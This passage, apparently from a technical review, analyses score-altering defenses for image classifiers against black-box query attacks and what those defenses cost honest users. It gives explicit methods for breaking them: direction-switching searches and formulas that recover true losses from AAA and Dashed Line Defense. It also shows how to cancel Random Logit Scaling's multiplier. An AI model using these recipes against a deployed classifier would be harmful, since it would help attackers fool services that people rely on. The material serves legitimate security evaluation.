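AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense return the same false scores for the same image every time, so averaging them over repeated queries doesn't reveal the true scores. But each defense follows a fixed rule, and an attacker who knows the rule may be able to work backward from the false scores to the true ones. Random Logit Scaling returns different scores each time, but it multiplies all the logits for a given query by the same number, and an attacker may be able to undo this too.

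### How much the attacker knows

Chen and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks on AAA are possible but demanding, because the attacker needs extra queries to identify the defense and must then design an attack against it. They describe attacker and defender as "double-blind", because the attacker knows neither the model nor the defense. Dashtbani and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the defense and its implementation but not the random multiplier, and who can repeat any query.

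The second assumption is safer. The code for all four defenses is public, so an operator can keep secret only which defense it uses and the settings. An attacker may not need to know which defense is in use, because some adaptive attacks also work fairly well on undefended models.

### Searching in both directions

The simplest way for an attacker to counter a reversed loss is to search for higher reported losses instead of lower ones. Under AAA-linear, an image with a true loss of 5 has a reported loss of 1. Starting from that image, the attacker will accept images with true losses of 4, 3 and 2, which AAA-linear reports as 2, 3 and 4. The search continues until the label changes.

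Chen and colleagues tested this themselves, using Square Attack with 100 queries per image on CIFAR-10. Searching in the opposite direction lowered AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%, and searching in both directions lowered it to 62.9%. AAA-sine's accuracy was 76.4% and 76.7% under the same two searches, compared with 78.3% under the ordinary attack. They concluded that the sine curve misleads adaptive attackers too.

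In 2026, two groups independently showed that this conclusion was wrong. Both let the attacker switch between accepting decreases and accepting increases in the reported loss whenever the search stalls. Under AAA-sine, an ordinary search, which accepts only decreases, gets stuck at a true loss of about 4.3, where the reported loss is 0.2. If the attacker then accepts increases, the reported loss can climb to 5.8 while the true loss falls to 1.7. The search stalls again there, so the attacker returns to accepting decreases, and both losses fall to zero together. The method wastes some queries because the reported loss also rises if the image moves back toward higher true losses.

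Dashtbani and colleagues' version, the Pendulum attack, changes direction after k failed attempts in a row. They added it to Square Attack and tested the combination on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 defended with AAA-sine.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.42% | 2,946 |

The Pendulum attack needs many more queries than the ordinary attack, partly because its average includes difficult images on which the ordinary attack fails. Even so, its average of 2,946 queries would have cost only about a dollar at the prices Ilyas and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues missed the weakness because they stopped their tests after 100 queries, far below that average.

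The reverse tactic of Fu and colleagues follows the same rule but waits for 23 failed attempts, the number they found helped the attacker most. With 2,500 queries on ImageNet, it cut RegNet-Y's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% when the model was defended by AAA-sine, and from 79.9% to 17.5% when it was defended by AAA-linear. AAA-linear was the best of the tested defenses against an ordinary Square Attack but the worst against the reverse tactic.

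The reverse tactic also undermines the double-blind argument. It reduced the accuracy of an undefended RegNet-Y to 6.9%, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary attack. An attacker who suspects AAA but isn't sure can therefore use the tactic on this model, since it is only slightly less effective if AAA is absent. The difference was larger on the more robust MaxViT-T, where undefended accuracy was 39.1% under the reverse tactic and 15.1% under the ordinary attack.

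### Dashed Line Defense against three adaptive searches

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to withstand attackers who reverse their search direction. Its reported loss switches between a rising upper branch and a falling lower one, so neither direction works for long.

They also tried two searches that sometimes accept an image that looks worse, which can free an attacker from a trap. The first accepts such an image half of the time. The second uses simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer later. If the reported loss rises by D, the attacker accepts the image with probability

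e^(−D/T)

where T, the temperature, starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step. It returns to 25 if the attacker accepts nothing for 20 steps in a row.

The table gives accuracy under attack, first for WideResNet-50 and then for RegNet-Y. All four searches use Square Attack's image changes and a limit of 2,500 queries.

| Search | No defense | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
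|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% / 3.1% | 53.3% / 53.8% | 52.4% / 61.7% | 73.4% / 79.9% | 72.3% / 76.4% |
| Reversal | 5.9% / 6.9% | 55.7% / 58.2% | 36.8% / 41.5% | 22.2% / 17.5% | 71.9% / 77.7% |
| Random acceptance | 36.4% / 32.4% | 53.1% / 56.3% | 55.8% / 62.1% | 70.8% / 76.7% | 64.8% / 69.4% |
| Annealing | 58.1% / 61.5% | 56.2% / 58.4% | 55.9% / 62.6% | 61.9% / 68.5% | 60.9% / 66.3% |

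Reversal had almost no effect on Dashed Line Defense. Annealing was the most effective of the four searches against it, but the defense still had a higher worst-case accuracy than the alternatives. On WideResNet-50, worst-case accuracy was 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense, 53.1% for input noise, 36.8% for AAA-sine and 22.2% for AAA-linear.

But annealing is a poor attack even without a defense. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with an accuracy of 58.1%, so Dashed Line Defense added less than three percentage points. In a second test, with an ℓ2 limit of 10 and 1,500 queries, the defended and undefended accuracies under annealing were within about one point of each other on all three models. The temperature schedule is a likely reason for the attack's weakness. At the start, the attacker has about a 96% chance of accepting an image whose loss is higher by 1. Without a reset, that chance takes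 about 950 steps to fall to 50%, so the search is close to a random walk for much of the budget.

Fu and colleagues describe their results as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but this holds only for the strategies they tested. The worst case for Dashed Line Defense comes from an attack that seldom works on any model, so it is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who makes better use of the reported scores.

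Their theory of reversal is also weaker than the experiment. Theorem 4.2 uses the same assumptions as their theorem on ordinary searches, including that one step changes the true loss by less than Δ. It states that a successful attacker must change direction at least

2·⌊(τ − 2Δ)/Δ⌋·p(1 − p)

times on average, where τ is the length of an interval and p is the probability of the upper branch. With τ = 6, Δ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the minimum is five reversals. At 23 failed attempts each, these would take 115 queries, a small part of the budget. The evidence that reversal fails therefore comes from the tests.

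In those tests, reversal became effective only when the upper branch covered less than 1.5% of each interval, which makes the curve nearly the same as AAA-linear's. Wider strips also weakened the defense against reversal, for the same reason.

### Recovering the true loss from AAA

A search that changes direction treats the reported loss as an unknown curve. An attacker who knows the curve can instead try to calculate the true loss and run an ordinary attack on that. The calculations below are derived from the published formulas, and no published experiment appears to have tried them in a query attack.

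AAA-linear is the easiest to invert. With its usual strength of α = 1, it reflects the true loss around the center c of its interval. The reported loss stays in the same interval, so the attacker can find c and reflect it back:

true loss = 2c − reported loss

With τ = 6, a reported loss of 11 lies between 6 and 12, so the midpoint c is 9 and the true loss is 7. If this decoding worked perfectly, the attacker could search as if the model were undefended.

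In practice, the result is approximate because AAA's confidence correction can push the reported loss below its target. This matters most near the edge of an interval. For example, a true loss of 11.5 should produce a reported loss of 6.5. If the correction lowers this to 5.9, the attacker places it in the wrong interval and calculates a true loss of 0.1. A random search that stored 0.1 as its lowest loss would reject many real improvements.

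The attacker also has to know τ. Chen and colleagues give a value of 6, but Dashtbani and colleagues used 4, which they attribute to the official code. An attacker could measure τ by changing an image in small steps, because AAA-linear's reported loss drops suddenly by 2τ when the true loss falls past the edge of an interval. If τ is 6, the drop is 12.

AAA-sine is harder to invert because up to three true losses in an interval produce the same reported loss. With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, a reported loss of 3.0 could mean a true loss of 0.59, 3.00 or 5.41. To tell them apart, the attacker could take small steps and track when the reported loss passes a peak or trough. Square Attack's larger changes could skip over these points, so a different search method might work better.

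### Recovering the true loss from Dashed Line Defense

The sudden switches in Dashed Line Defense disrupt a search but do little to hide the true loss from an attacker who knows the settings. In the lowest interval, with τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the upper branch covers reported losses from 1.8 to 6 and the lower branch those from 0 to 1.8. The two ranges meet only at 1.8, so the attacker can tell from the reported loss which branch produced it.

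Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains the reported loss, and let r be the reported loss minus b. Then

true loss = b + (r − 1.8)/0.7 if r is above 1.8

true loss = b + (1.8 − r)/0.3 if r is below 1.8

For a reported loss of 10.0, b = 6 and r = 4.0, so the true loss is 9.14. The same formulas undo the misleading result described earlier, where the true loss fell from 4.75 to 4.00 but the reported loss rose from 0.38 to 0.60. An attacker who decodes both values sees the improvement and accepts it.

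Rounding is a minor obstacle to decoding. Decoding multiplies any error in the reported loss by 1.4 on the upper branch and 3.3 on the lower one. If the service rounds the logits to two decimals, the decoded loss is off by at most about 0.03. That would make gradient estimates with very small steps less accurate, but it would barely affect a random search that makes large changes.

Fu and colleagues recognize that the randomized version of their defense, the one in their theorems, is easy to bypass. An attacker can repeat a query until both branches have appeared, then minimize the larger value, which always rises with the true loss. They calculate that this takes 1 + 1/(p(1 − p)) queries on average, or five when p = 0.5. The correct average is

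1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

which is three when p = 0.5. The first query always reveals one branch, and the other then takes two more on average. The attack is therefore cheaper than they estimated.

An attacker who knows τ and h needs only one answer to recover the true loss, even in the randomized version. If the true loss is 8.0, the defense reports either 9.2 or 7.2, and the attacker can use the formulas to convert either answer back to 8.0. An attacker who knows neither setting can subtract the lower answer from the higher one to get 2.0, which is the distance of the true loss from the lower end of its interval, whatever the value of h.

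For this reason, Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version, which gives identical images identical answers. But the strips that determine the branch are only 0.12 wide, so an attacker could query slightly different copies of an image instead. A change that moves the true loss by about 0.12 usually switches the branch, so the larger answer comes from the upper branch, and the attacker can minimize it without knowing the settings. The changes add an error of about 0.1 to the loss, which again affects a search that takes large steps less.

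Dashed Line Defense also leaves every logit except the highest unchanged, so the differences between those logits remain correct. An attacker could ignore the altered score and search for images that raise one rival class's logit relative to the other unchanged logits. This would not always bring the rival closer to the top class, but it would give the attacker a true signal to follow.

### Canceling the random multiplier

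In Random Logit Scaling, the multiplier m cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. A convenient choice is

(correct class − highest other class)/(highest logit − lowest logit)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is 1/2. If m = 3, the logits become 6, 3 and 0, and the ratio is still 1/2. The ratio falls below zero exactly when the margin loss does, so an attacker can minimize it directly. The search may waste some steps on changes that widen the spread of the logits without reducing the margin, but the answers contain no randomness.

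The calculation also works with probabilities, since the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Dashtbani and colleagues give the equation behind this in their proof that scaling preserves the label. In their threat model, the service returns the scaled logits themselves, which makes the calculation easier. The only adaptive attack they report against their defense is averaging, which requires many repeated queries, while using the ratio would require no repeats.

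A service that returns rounded probabilities can make the ratio hard to calculate. Rounding to four decimals turns any probability below 0.00005 into zero. With the average multiplier of 5.25 from the narrower range, the runner-up's probability rounds to zero once the true margin exceeds about 1.9, and the lowest class's probability does so sooner.

The wider range of 0.5 to 1,000 hides more information. If the logits span a range of 5, the smallest probability at m = 20 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. With larger multipliers, it rounds to zero. About 2% of the draws are below 20, so the attacker would need about 50 repeats to get a usable answer. This would raise the 115 queries that Square Attack averaged on the undefended ResNet-18 to nearly 6,000, a large increase but still within the usual query budget.

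### Recovery attacks in model stealing

Attackers who steal models have already tried to undo changes to a model's outputs. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker knows the defense well enough to reproduce it and has unlimited queries. Their Bayes Attack builds a table of possible true scores and the false scores the defense would return for each. When the defense returns false scores, the attacker finds the matching entries and averages their true scores. This average has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate.

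A complete table would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues sample only score lists close to the true answer. Because a real attacker would not know where to sample, the reduced version is more a stress test for defenses than a practical attack.

Model stealing also tolerates errors that would ruin a query attack. Scores need only be accurate enough to train a copy, but a query attacker must tell which of two nearly identical images has the lower loss, and a small error in each score can reverse the answer. For AAA-sine, the three possible losses are 0.59, 3.00 and 5.41, so their average of 3.00 could be wrong by 2.4. For randomized defenses, Tang and colleagues suggest averaging repeated answers, whereas the ratio above removes the random multiplier from a single answer.

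Other recovery methods rely less on knowing the exact formula. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes the Smoothing Attack, in which a model thief averages the predictions for several altered versions of each input. *BESA* (2025) introduces an attack that detects and restores altered outputs from encoders, networks that return lists of features rather than class scores. Either approach might be adapted to query attacks, but the restored scores would have to be accurate enough to compare neighboring images.

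### Gradient Confusion Defense against adaptive attackers

Gradient Confusion Defense is harder to invert than the other three. It sets the false probabilities using the Jacobian, which describes how the logits change with each pixel. Two images with identical true scores can receive different false ones, so an attacker cannot recover the true scores from the false ones alone.

Javeri and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet images to run the Pendulum attack with k = 10 on ViT-B/16, the model from the averaging test described earlier. They judge each defense by the more successful of the two attacks. The Pendulum attack was more successful against Gradient Confusion Defense, with a success rate of 30.12%, and AAA-sine, with 40.53%. Averaging was more successful against Random Logit Scaling, with 36.19%.

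The worst case in the paper's own tests is probably higher than 30.12%. The ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion Defense on 33.83% of images with the same model. Javeri and colleagues don't state which distance measure the adaptive tests used, but if it was also ℓ∞, both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary one. Counting the ordinary attack would reduce the defense's lead over Random Logit Scaling to 2.4 percentage points, little more than the sampling error for 1,000 images.

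Neither adaptive attack suits this defense. Averaging only wastes queries, as noted earlier. Reversing the search helps when the false gradient points away from the true one, as it does in parts of AAA's curve. But Javeri and colleagues measured average angles below 90° in every case for their own defense, so an ordinary search moves in roughly the right direction and reversing it is counterproductive. The limit of 1,000 queries was also low for the Pendulum attack, which needed almost three times as many on average when it succeeded on CIFAR-10.

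Javeri and colleagues argue that averaging can remove random errors but not a consistent bias in the gradient. This is true of an attacker who only averages, but one who knows the defense could try to model the bias. The defense depends on the matrix JᵀJ, which has 55 distinct entries for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacker could estimate these entries from a substitute model, calculate the false probabilities that various true scores would produce, and keep the true scores whose false probabilities match the target's answer. It is unknown whether a substitute's Jacobian is close enough to the target's for this to work, and Javeri and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

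On ImageNet, the attacker might not need the Jacobian, because rescaling the list preserves the ratios among the 980 probabilities that the defense does not alter. As with Dashed Line Defense, the attacker could use these ratios to move toward a rival class, as long as that class is not among the 20 altered ones.

A simpler experiment would average the answers for slightly different copies of each image. Averaging would smooth out the sudden jumps between neighboring images that, as suggested earlier, may be part of how the defense works, but it would leave a steady bias in place. The result would also help show whether the jumps or the bias provides the protection.

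## What the defenses cost in accuracy, confidence and computation

These defenses apply to every query, so honest users also get some wrong labels or misleading scores, and the operator may need extra computation.

### Clean accuracy

Qin and colleagues measured how much accuracy input noise and retraining cost on ordinary images.

| Model | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
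| No defense | 96.60% | 74.90% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 73.00% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy images | 91.72% | 74.70% |
| Fine-tuning + noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.40% | 71.15% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 61.60% |
| Adversarial training + noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.40% | 58.15% |

On CIFAR-10, input noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by three percentage points, nearly doubling the share of wrong labels from 3.4% to 6.4%. Fine-tuning allowed much larger noise while lowering accuracy by only another 1.2 points. Most of the loss came from the fine-tuning itself, which took 50 passes through the training data and lowered accuracy to 91.72% before the defender added any noise to queries.

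Adversarial training cost far more, especially on ImageNet, where the model lost almost 17 points when the defender combined it with noise.

The accuracy lost to noise also varies widely between models. The next table gives the losses, in percentage points, that Dashtbani and colleagues measured in their tests. The first three models are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for ImageNet.

| Defense | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28 | ResNet-50 |
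|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.9 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.44 | 0.51 | 3.95 | 2.1 |
| Logit noise, σ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 2.99 | 0.72 | 0.2 |

Feature noise reduced accuracy more than any other design on VGG-16 and less than any other on ResNet-50, partly because Dashtbani and colleagues chose the amount of feature noise separately for each model to get the best protection. Logit noise reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, because with a thousand classes there are many more wrong classes whose scores the noise could raise above the correct one's.

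Small differences in such figures mean little. Using 1,000 images, Javeri and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 in the table. If noise changes about 40 of the 1,000 predicted labels, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, chance alone typically shifts accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The drop in accuracy also understates how many labels noise changes. Fu and colleagues tested only ImageNet images that their models had labeled correctly without noise. Noise of 0.01 made 1.4% to 2.6% of these labels wrong, depending on the model, and noise of 0.02 made 2.5% to 4.3% wrong. Losing 4.2% of its correct answers would lower a 75%-accurate model's accuracy by about 3.2 points, but the measured losses for ResNet-50 at this noise level were 1.9 and 2.1 points. Differences between the models may explain some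 of this gap, but noise also corrects some wrong labels, which offsets part of the loss.

Defenses that alter only the scores should not reduce accuracy, and Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion Defense did not. In the tests by Javeri and colleagues, AAA-sine lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50, probably because AAA searches for its false logits numerically and sometimes targets a margin close to zero, where a small error puts another class on top.

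### Which users get the wrong labels

Input noise does not affect all users equally. If the loss is linear near an image, the noise shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of ν‖∇f‖. The label changes when the shift is negative and larger than the margin, so

P(label changes) = Φ(−margin/(ν‖∇f‖))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.04 for noise of 0.01. Using that figure, and doubling it for noise of 0.02, gives the following probabilities.

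| Margin loss | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.02 | 30.9% | 40.1% |

The user with the clear image never notices the defense, but the user with the most ambiguous image gets a different label almost a third of the time, even with the smaller noise. An average error of 3% could therefore mean that one user in ten gets a wrong label 30% of the time and the other nine are unaffected. The difference between these users is probably larger in practice, because probabilities change more slowly when the model is very confident, so the noise shifts a wide margin less than a narrow one.

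The table also suggests why doubling the noise can more than double the loss of accuracy. An image with a margin of 0.10 is fairly safe at the lower noise level but at real risk at the higher one. In the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, doubling the noise roughly quadrupled the accuracy loss on all three CIFAR-10 models.

### Why the server can't simply average the noise away

An operator could try to restore accuracy by classifying several noisy copies of each image and returning the average scores or the most common label. Qin and colleagues object that this puts a heavy load on the server and helps the attacker estimate the gradient more accurately.

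Suppose the server averages eight copies with noise of 0.02. For an image whose margin equals one standard deviation of the noise, the chance of a changed label falls from 16% to 0.2%. But an attacker with a step of 0.01 also gets the wrong sign in only 25% of comparisons instead of 39%, because the server does the averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do by repeating queries.

For a linear loss, the operator could have had the same result with an eighth of the computation by classifying one copy with noise of about 0.007 instead of averaging eight copies with noise of 0.02. Averaging has a further benefit only when the noise is large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, as in randomized smoothing, and noise that large lowers accuracy.

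### Calibration

Many users also need to know how far to trust the label. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

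The first two columns of figures in the next table come from Dashtbani and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column, from Javeri and colleagues, covers 1,000 ImageNet images. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Defense | Calibration error | Average score change, CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) | Average score change, ImageNet (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0268 | 0 | 0 |
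| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.0302 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 0.0454 | 0.087 | – |
| Logit noise, σ = 1 | 0.0263 | 0.024 | 0.26 |
| Feature noise | 0.0267 | 0.028 | – |
| AAA-sine | 0.0220 | – | 0.28 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.0401 | 0.022 | 0.33 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.027 | – |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | – | – | 0.58 |

Logit noise and feature noise hardly affected calibration, but the larger input noise and Random Logit Scaling made it considerably worse. With the widest range of Random Logit Scaling, the calibration error was about the same as if the model were 100% confident in every answer. That error would be 0.0447, because the ResNet-18 mislabels 4.47% of the images. The scores returned at this setting are therefore probably so close to 0 or 1 that honest users learn little beyond the label.

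AAA improved calibration. Chen and colleagues found that AAA-linear also lowered calibration error, from 3.52% to 2.46% on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 and from 5.42% to 4.30% on an ImageNet WideResNet-50. Input noise raised the error on these models to 6.32% and 5.79%, respectively. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AAA-linear cut the error from 18.96% to 5.93%.

But an operator could apply AAA's confidence correction without any defense, so the fairer comparison is with an undefended model that has had the correction. That model might well be better calibrated than AAA. Chen and colleagues also found that AAA settings which misled attackers more tended to raise the calibration error.

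Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being informative about individual images. If a service using this ResNet-18 reported the model's accuracy, 95.53%, as its confidence for every CIFAR-10 image, its calibration error would be zero, but users could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

### Why two papers rank the distortion differently

Random Logit Scaling with the narrower range changed the scores least in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. But Javeri and colleagues found that it changed them three times as much as input noise did, and more than logit noise or AAA did. Both results can be right because the groups used different datasets and measured distance differently.

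A CIFAR-10 model already gives the top class a probability near 100% for most images, so multiplying its logits by a large number barely changes the probabilities. ImageNet models give the top class a lower probability, which a typical multiplier can raise from, for example, 60% to nearly 100%.

The distance measure matters too. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes, while the ℓ2 distance squares them first and so gives little weight to many small ones. Suppose a defense takes 0.3 of probability from the top class. If it gives all of that to one other class, the ℓ1 distance is 0.6 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.42. If it spreads the 0.3 evenly over 300 other classes, the ℓ1 distance is still 0.6, but the ℓ2 distance falls to 0.30.

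Gradient Confusion Defense altered the scores most, by an average of 0.58, which is above its nominal limit of 0.5. It changed every image's scores by at least 0.07, whereas the smallest change under each of the other four defenses rounded to 0.00. Javeri and colleagues accept the larger change in order to change the direction of the attacker's gradient.

A low average can hide large changes in the model's output for a few images. The largest ℓ2 change from input noise of 0.02 was 1.413, almost exactly √2, which is the change when a model switches from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. The largest change from Random Logit Scaling was 0.68 with the narrower range and 0.791 with the wider one, because the method never changes the top class.

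### What a deliberately false score is worth

Neither calibration error nor average distortion measures whether a user can still make good decisions with the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues mention that their defense could harm out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, often by checking for a small gap between the two highest scores. They also mention possible harm in medicine, where a clinic may want to rely only on confident predictions.

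Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a specialist. For one scan, two diagnoses share nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 1, so the confidence before scaling is 73%. With Random Logit Scaling, the reported confidence exceeds 90% whenever the multiplier is above 2.2. This happens 82% of the time with the range 0.5 to 10 and 99.8% of the time with the range 0.5 to 1,000, so the specialist would rarely see the scan. Out-of-distribution detection would fail in the same way, because the multiplier usually widens the small gap between logits that should have revealed an unfamiliar input.

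Dashed Line Defense can cause the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues point out that it never changes the margin by more than τ, but with τ = 6 this is a weak guarantee. A true logit margin of 5.94 falls on the lower branch, and the defense returns 0.02. If two diagnoses share nearly all the probability, the confidence drops from 99.7% to 50.4%, and the specialist receives a scan that needed no review. Fu and colleagues recommend a larger τ only when exact scores are less important.

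With Gradient Confusion Defense, the second most likely answer may be wrong, as when fox replaced dog in the earlier example. Even though the top label is correct, a wrong second answer could be worse than none for a doctor who wants to know which other disease to rule out.

Any method that let honest users recover the true scores would also help attackers. However, the operator still has the true scores and could use them to make a decision before altering them, for example by marking a scan "refer to a specialist". An attacker would learn which side of the referral threshold the scan was on, which is much less information than a full list of scores. This works only if the operator knows in advance what decisions its users need to make.

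### Answers that change between identical queries

If random noise changes an image's label with probability q, two answers to the same query disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For the most ambiguous image in the table above, with noise of 0.01, the probability of disagreement is 43%.

Random Logit Scaling changes the reported confidence but not the label. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the true confidence in "cat" is 67%, but the service might report 51% on one query and 99% on the next. This makes errors hard to reproduce, and someone who disputes an automated decision may be unable to obtain the same result again. The operator can reproduce a disputed result if it records the random numbers used for each query.

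Under a fixed defense, a small change to an image can still greatly change the reported confidence. In the earlier example, the margin reported by Dashed Line Defense fell from 5.20 to 0.38 when the true margin fell only from 4.85 to 4.75. With two leading classes, the confidence would drop from 99% to 59%. Saving a photograph again at a slightly different quality might be enough to cause this.

### Extra computation

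Adding noise, multiplying logits or applying the Dashed Line Defense formula takes almost no time. AAA is slower because it runs 100 optimization steps. When Chen and colleagues timed it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28, the average time per image rose by 14%, from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds. Using 60 steps reduced the increase to 8% without changing accuracy after 100 queries of Square Attack.

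These averages may understate the delay for a single user. The optimization adds less than 0.2% to the arithmetic of a prediction, but its steps must run one after another. A server that processes many images together can spread this time across them, but a user who submits a single image must wait for all 100 steps. Dashtbani and colleagues raise this delay as a concern for self-driving cars, which require fast predictions.

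Javeri and colleagues report that Gradient Confusion Defense increases inference time by about 15%, mainly because it needs the Jacobian. This is surprisingly little, since computing even one gradient normally takes about as long as the prediction itself, and the defense must then solve an optimization problem. The increase may look small because the measured time includes other work, such as loading images. The defense also needs access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a model through someone else's service could add Dashed Line Defense or Random Logit Scaling but not Gradient Confusion Defense.

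### The cost of a pool of models

Defenses that keep replacing their pools of models require continual training. Amich and colleagues tested Morphence-2.0 with five pools of ten models each and replaced each pool after 1,000 queries, so the defender had to prepare one model for every 100 queries. Most of the CIFAR-10 models also needed adversarial training.

To avoid running out, Amich and colleagues keep finished pools in reserve. They require

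K·Q·T_q > T_n

where K is the number of pools in reserve, Q is the number of queries each pool answers, T_q is the time per query, and T_n is the time needed to build a new pool. But a reserve only postpones a shortage. In the long run, each pool has to last at least as long as its replacement takes to build. A service that answers 100 queries a second would use up a pool of ten models every ten seconds if it replaced pools after 1,000 queries. If building one took an hour, the operator could replace the pool only every 360,000 queries or would have to build hundreds of pools at once.

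Storage is a smaller problem. A network the size of ResNet-50 takes about 100 megabytes, so an active pool of ten models and a reserve pool of the same size would need about two gigabytes. But each query may need more computation, because several models and the detector of suspicious inputs have to process it.

Morphence-2.0 loses more accuracy when its detector has a lower threshold for flagging inputs as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model was 83.63% accurate. Morphence-2.0 reached 83.34% when the threshold was the 95th percentile of the detector's scores for ordinary images, and 79.44% when it was the 90th. With the lower threshold, more ordinary images go to the adversarially trained models, which are less accurate on them. A single adversarially trained model reached 75.37%.

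The small loss at the higher threshold comes with a weakness. In this test, nine of the ten models in each pool had adversarial training, so every input that looked ordinary went to the one remaining model. Until the pool expired, most honest users and any attacker whose images passed the detector were using the same fixed classifier.

### Withholding or rounding the scores

The simplest alternative to returning false scores is to return no scores. This doesn't reduce accuracy or add computation, and it doesn't mislead anyone. Chen and colleagues argue that real services need to return confidence scores so that users know when the model is likely to be wrong. That is a good reason to return true scores but a weaker reason to return altered ones.

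Their own tests allow a rough comparison. They attacked a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack and with RamBo, a decision-based attack. The table gives accuracy after 2,500 queries at different ℓ2 perturbation limits.

| ℓ2 limit | Labels only, RamBo | True scores, Square Attack | AAA-linear scores, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
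| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

Up to a limit of 1.5, withholding the scores protected the model better than AAA did. AAA appears much better at 2.5 only because the attacker in that column kept using the scores. An attacker could ignore them and run RamBo against AAA, which would again reduce accuracy to about 10%. Against an attacker who chooses the better of the two attacks, AAA is never safer than returning labels alone. The same holds for every defense that leaves the labels unchanged, because its answers contain the label plus other information.

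The results for RamBo overstate the protection from withholding scores, because HopSkipJump was far more effective at a limit of 1.0 in the tests by Byun and colleagues. Altering the scores doesn't hinder HopSkipJump either, so its success is no reason to alter scores instead of withholding them. An operator could withhold the scores and also add input noise, but the noise would reduce accuracy.

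Rounding each probability to the nearest tenth is a compromise that changes it by at most 0.05, and users know this limit. In the clinic example, a confidence of 73% would appear as 70%, and the scan would go to the specialist.

Rounding also hides small changes from an attacker. In the two-pixel example, rounding to one decimal would turn the margin losses of 0.100, 0.110 and 0.130 all into 0.1, and the attacker would learn nothing about the slope. Rounding them to two decimals would hide nothing. With one decimal, a confidence of 99.9% would appear as 100% until it fell below 95%, so at first the attacker would learn no more than from the label.

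Rounding gives limited protection, because an attacker can make larger changes or look for the points where the rounded score switches. If the score switches from 0.9 to 0.8 at a true probability of 0.85, the attacker can treat that point as a boundary, follow it with the methods of a decision-based attack, and then move on to the next switch. The 2021 study of output noise found rounding less effective than random noise. The tests of AAA, Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense did not include rounding as a baseline, so they don't show how much more protection false scores give than rounded ones.
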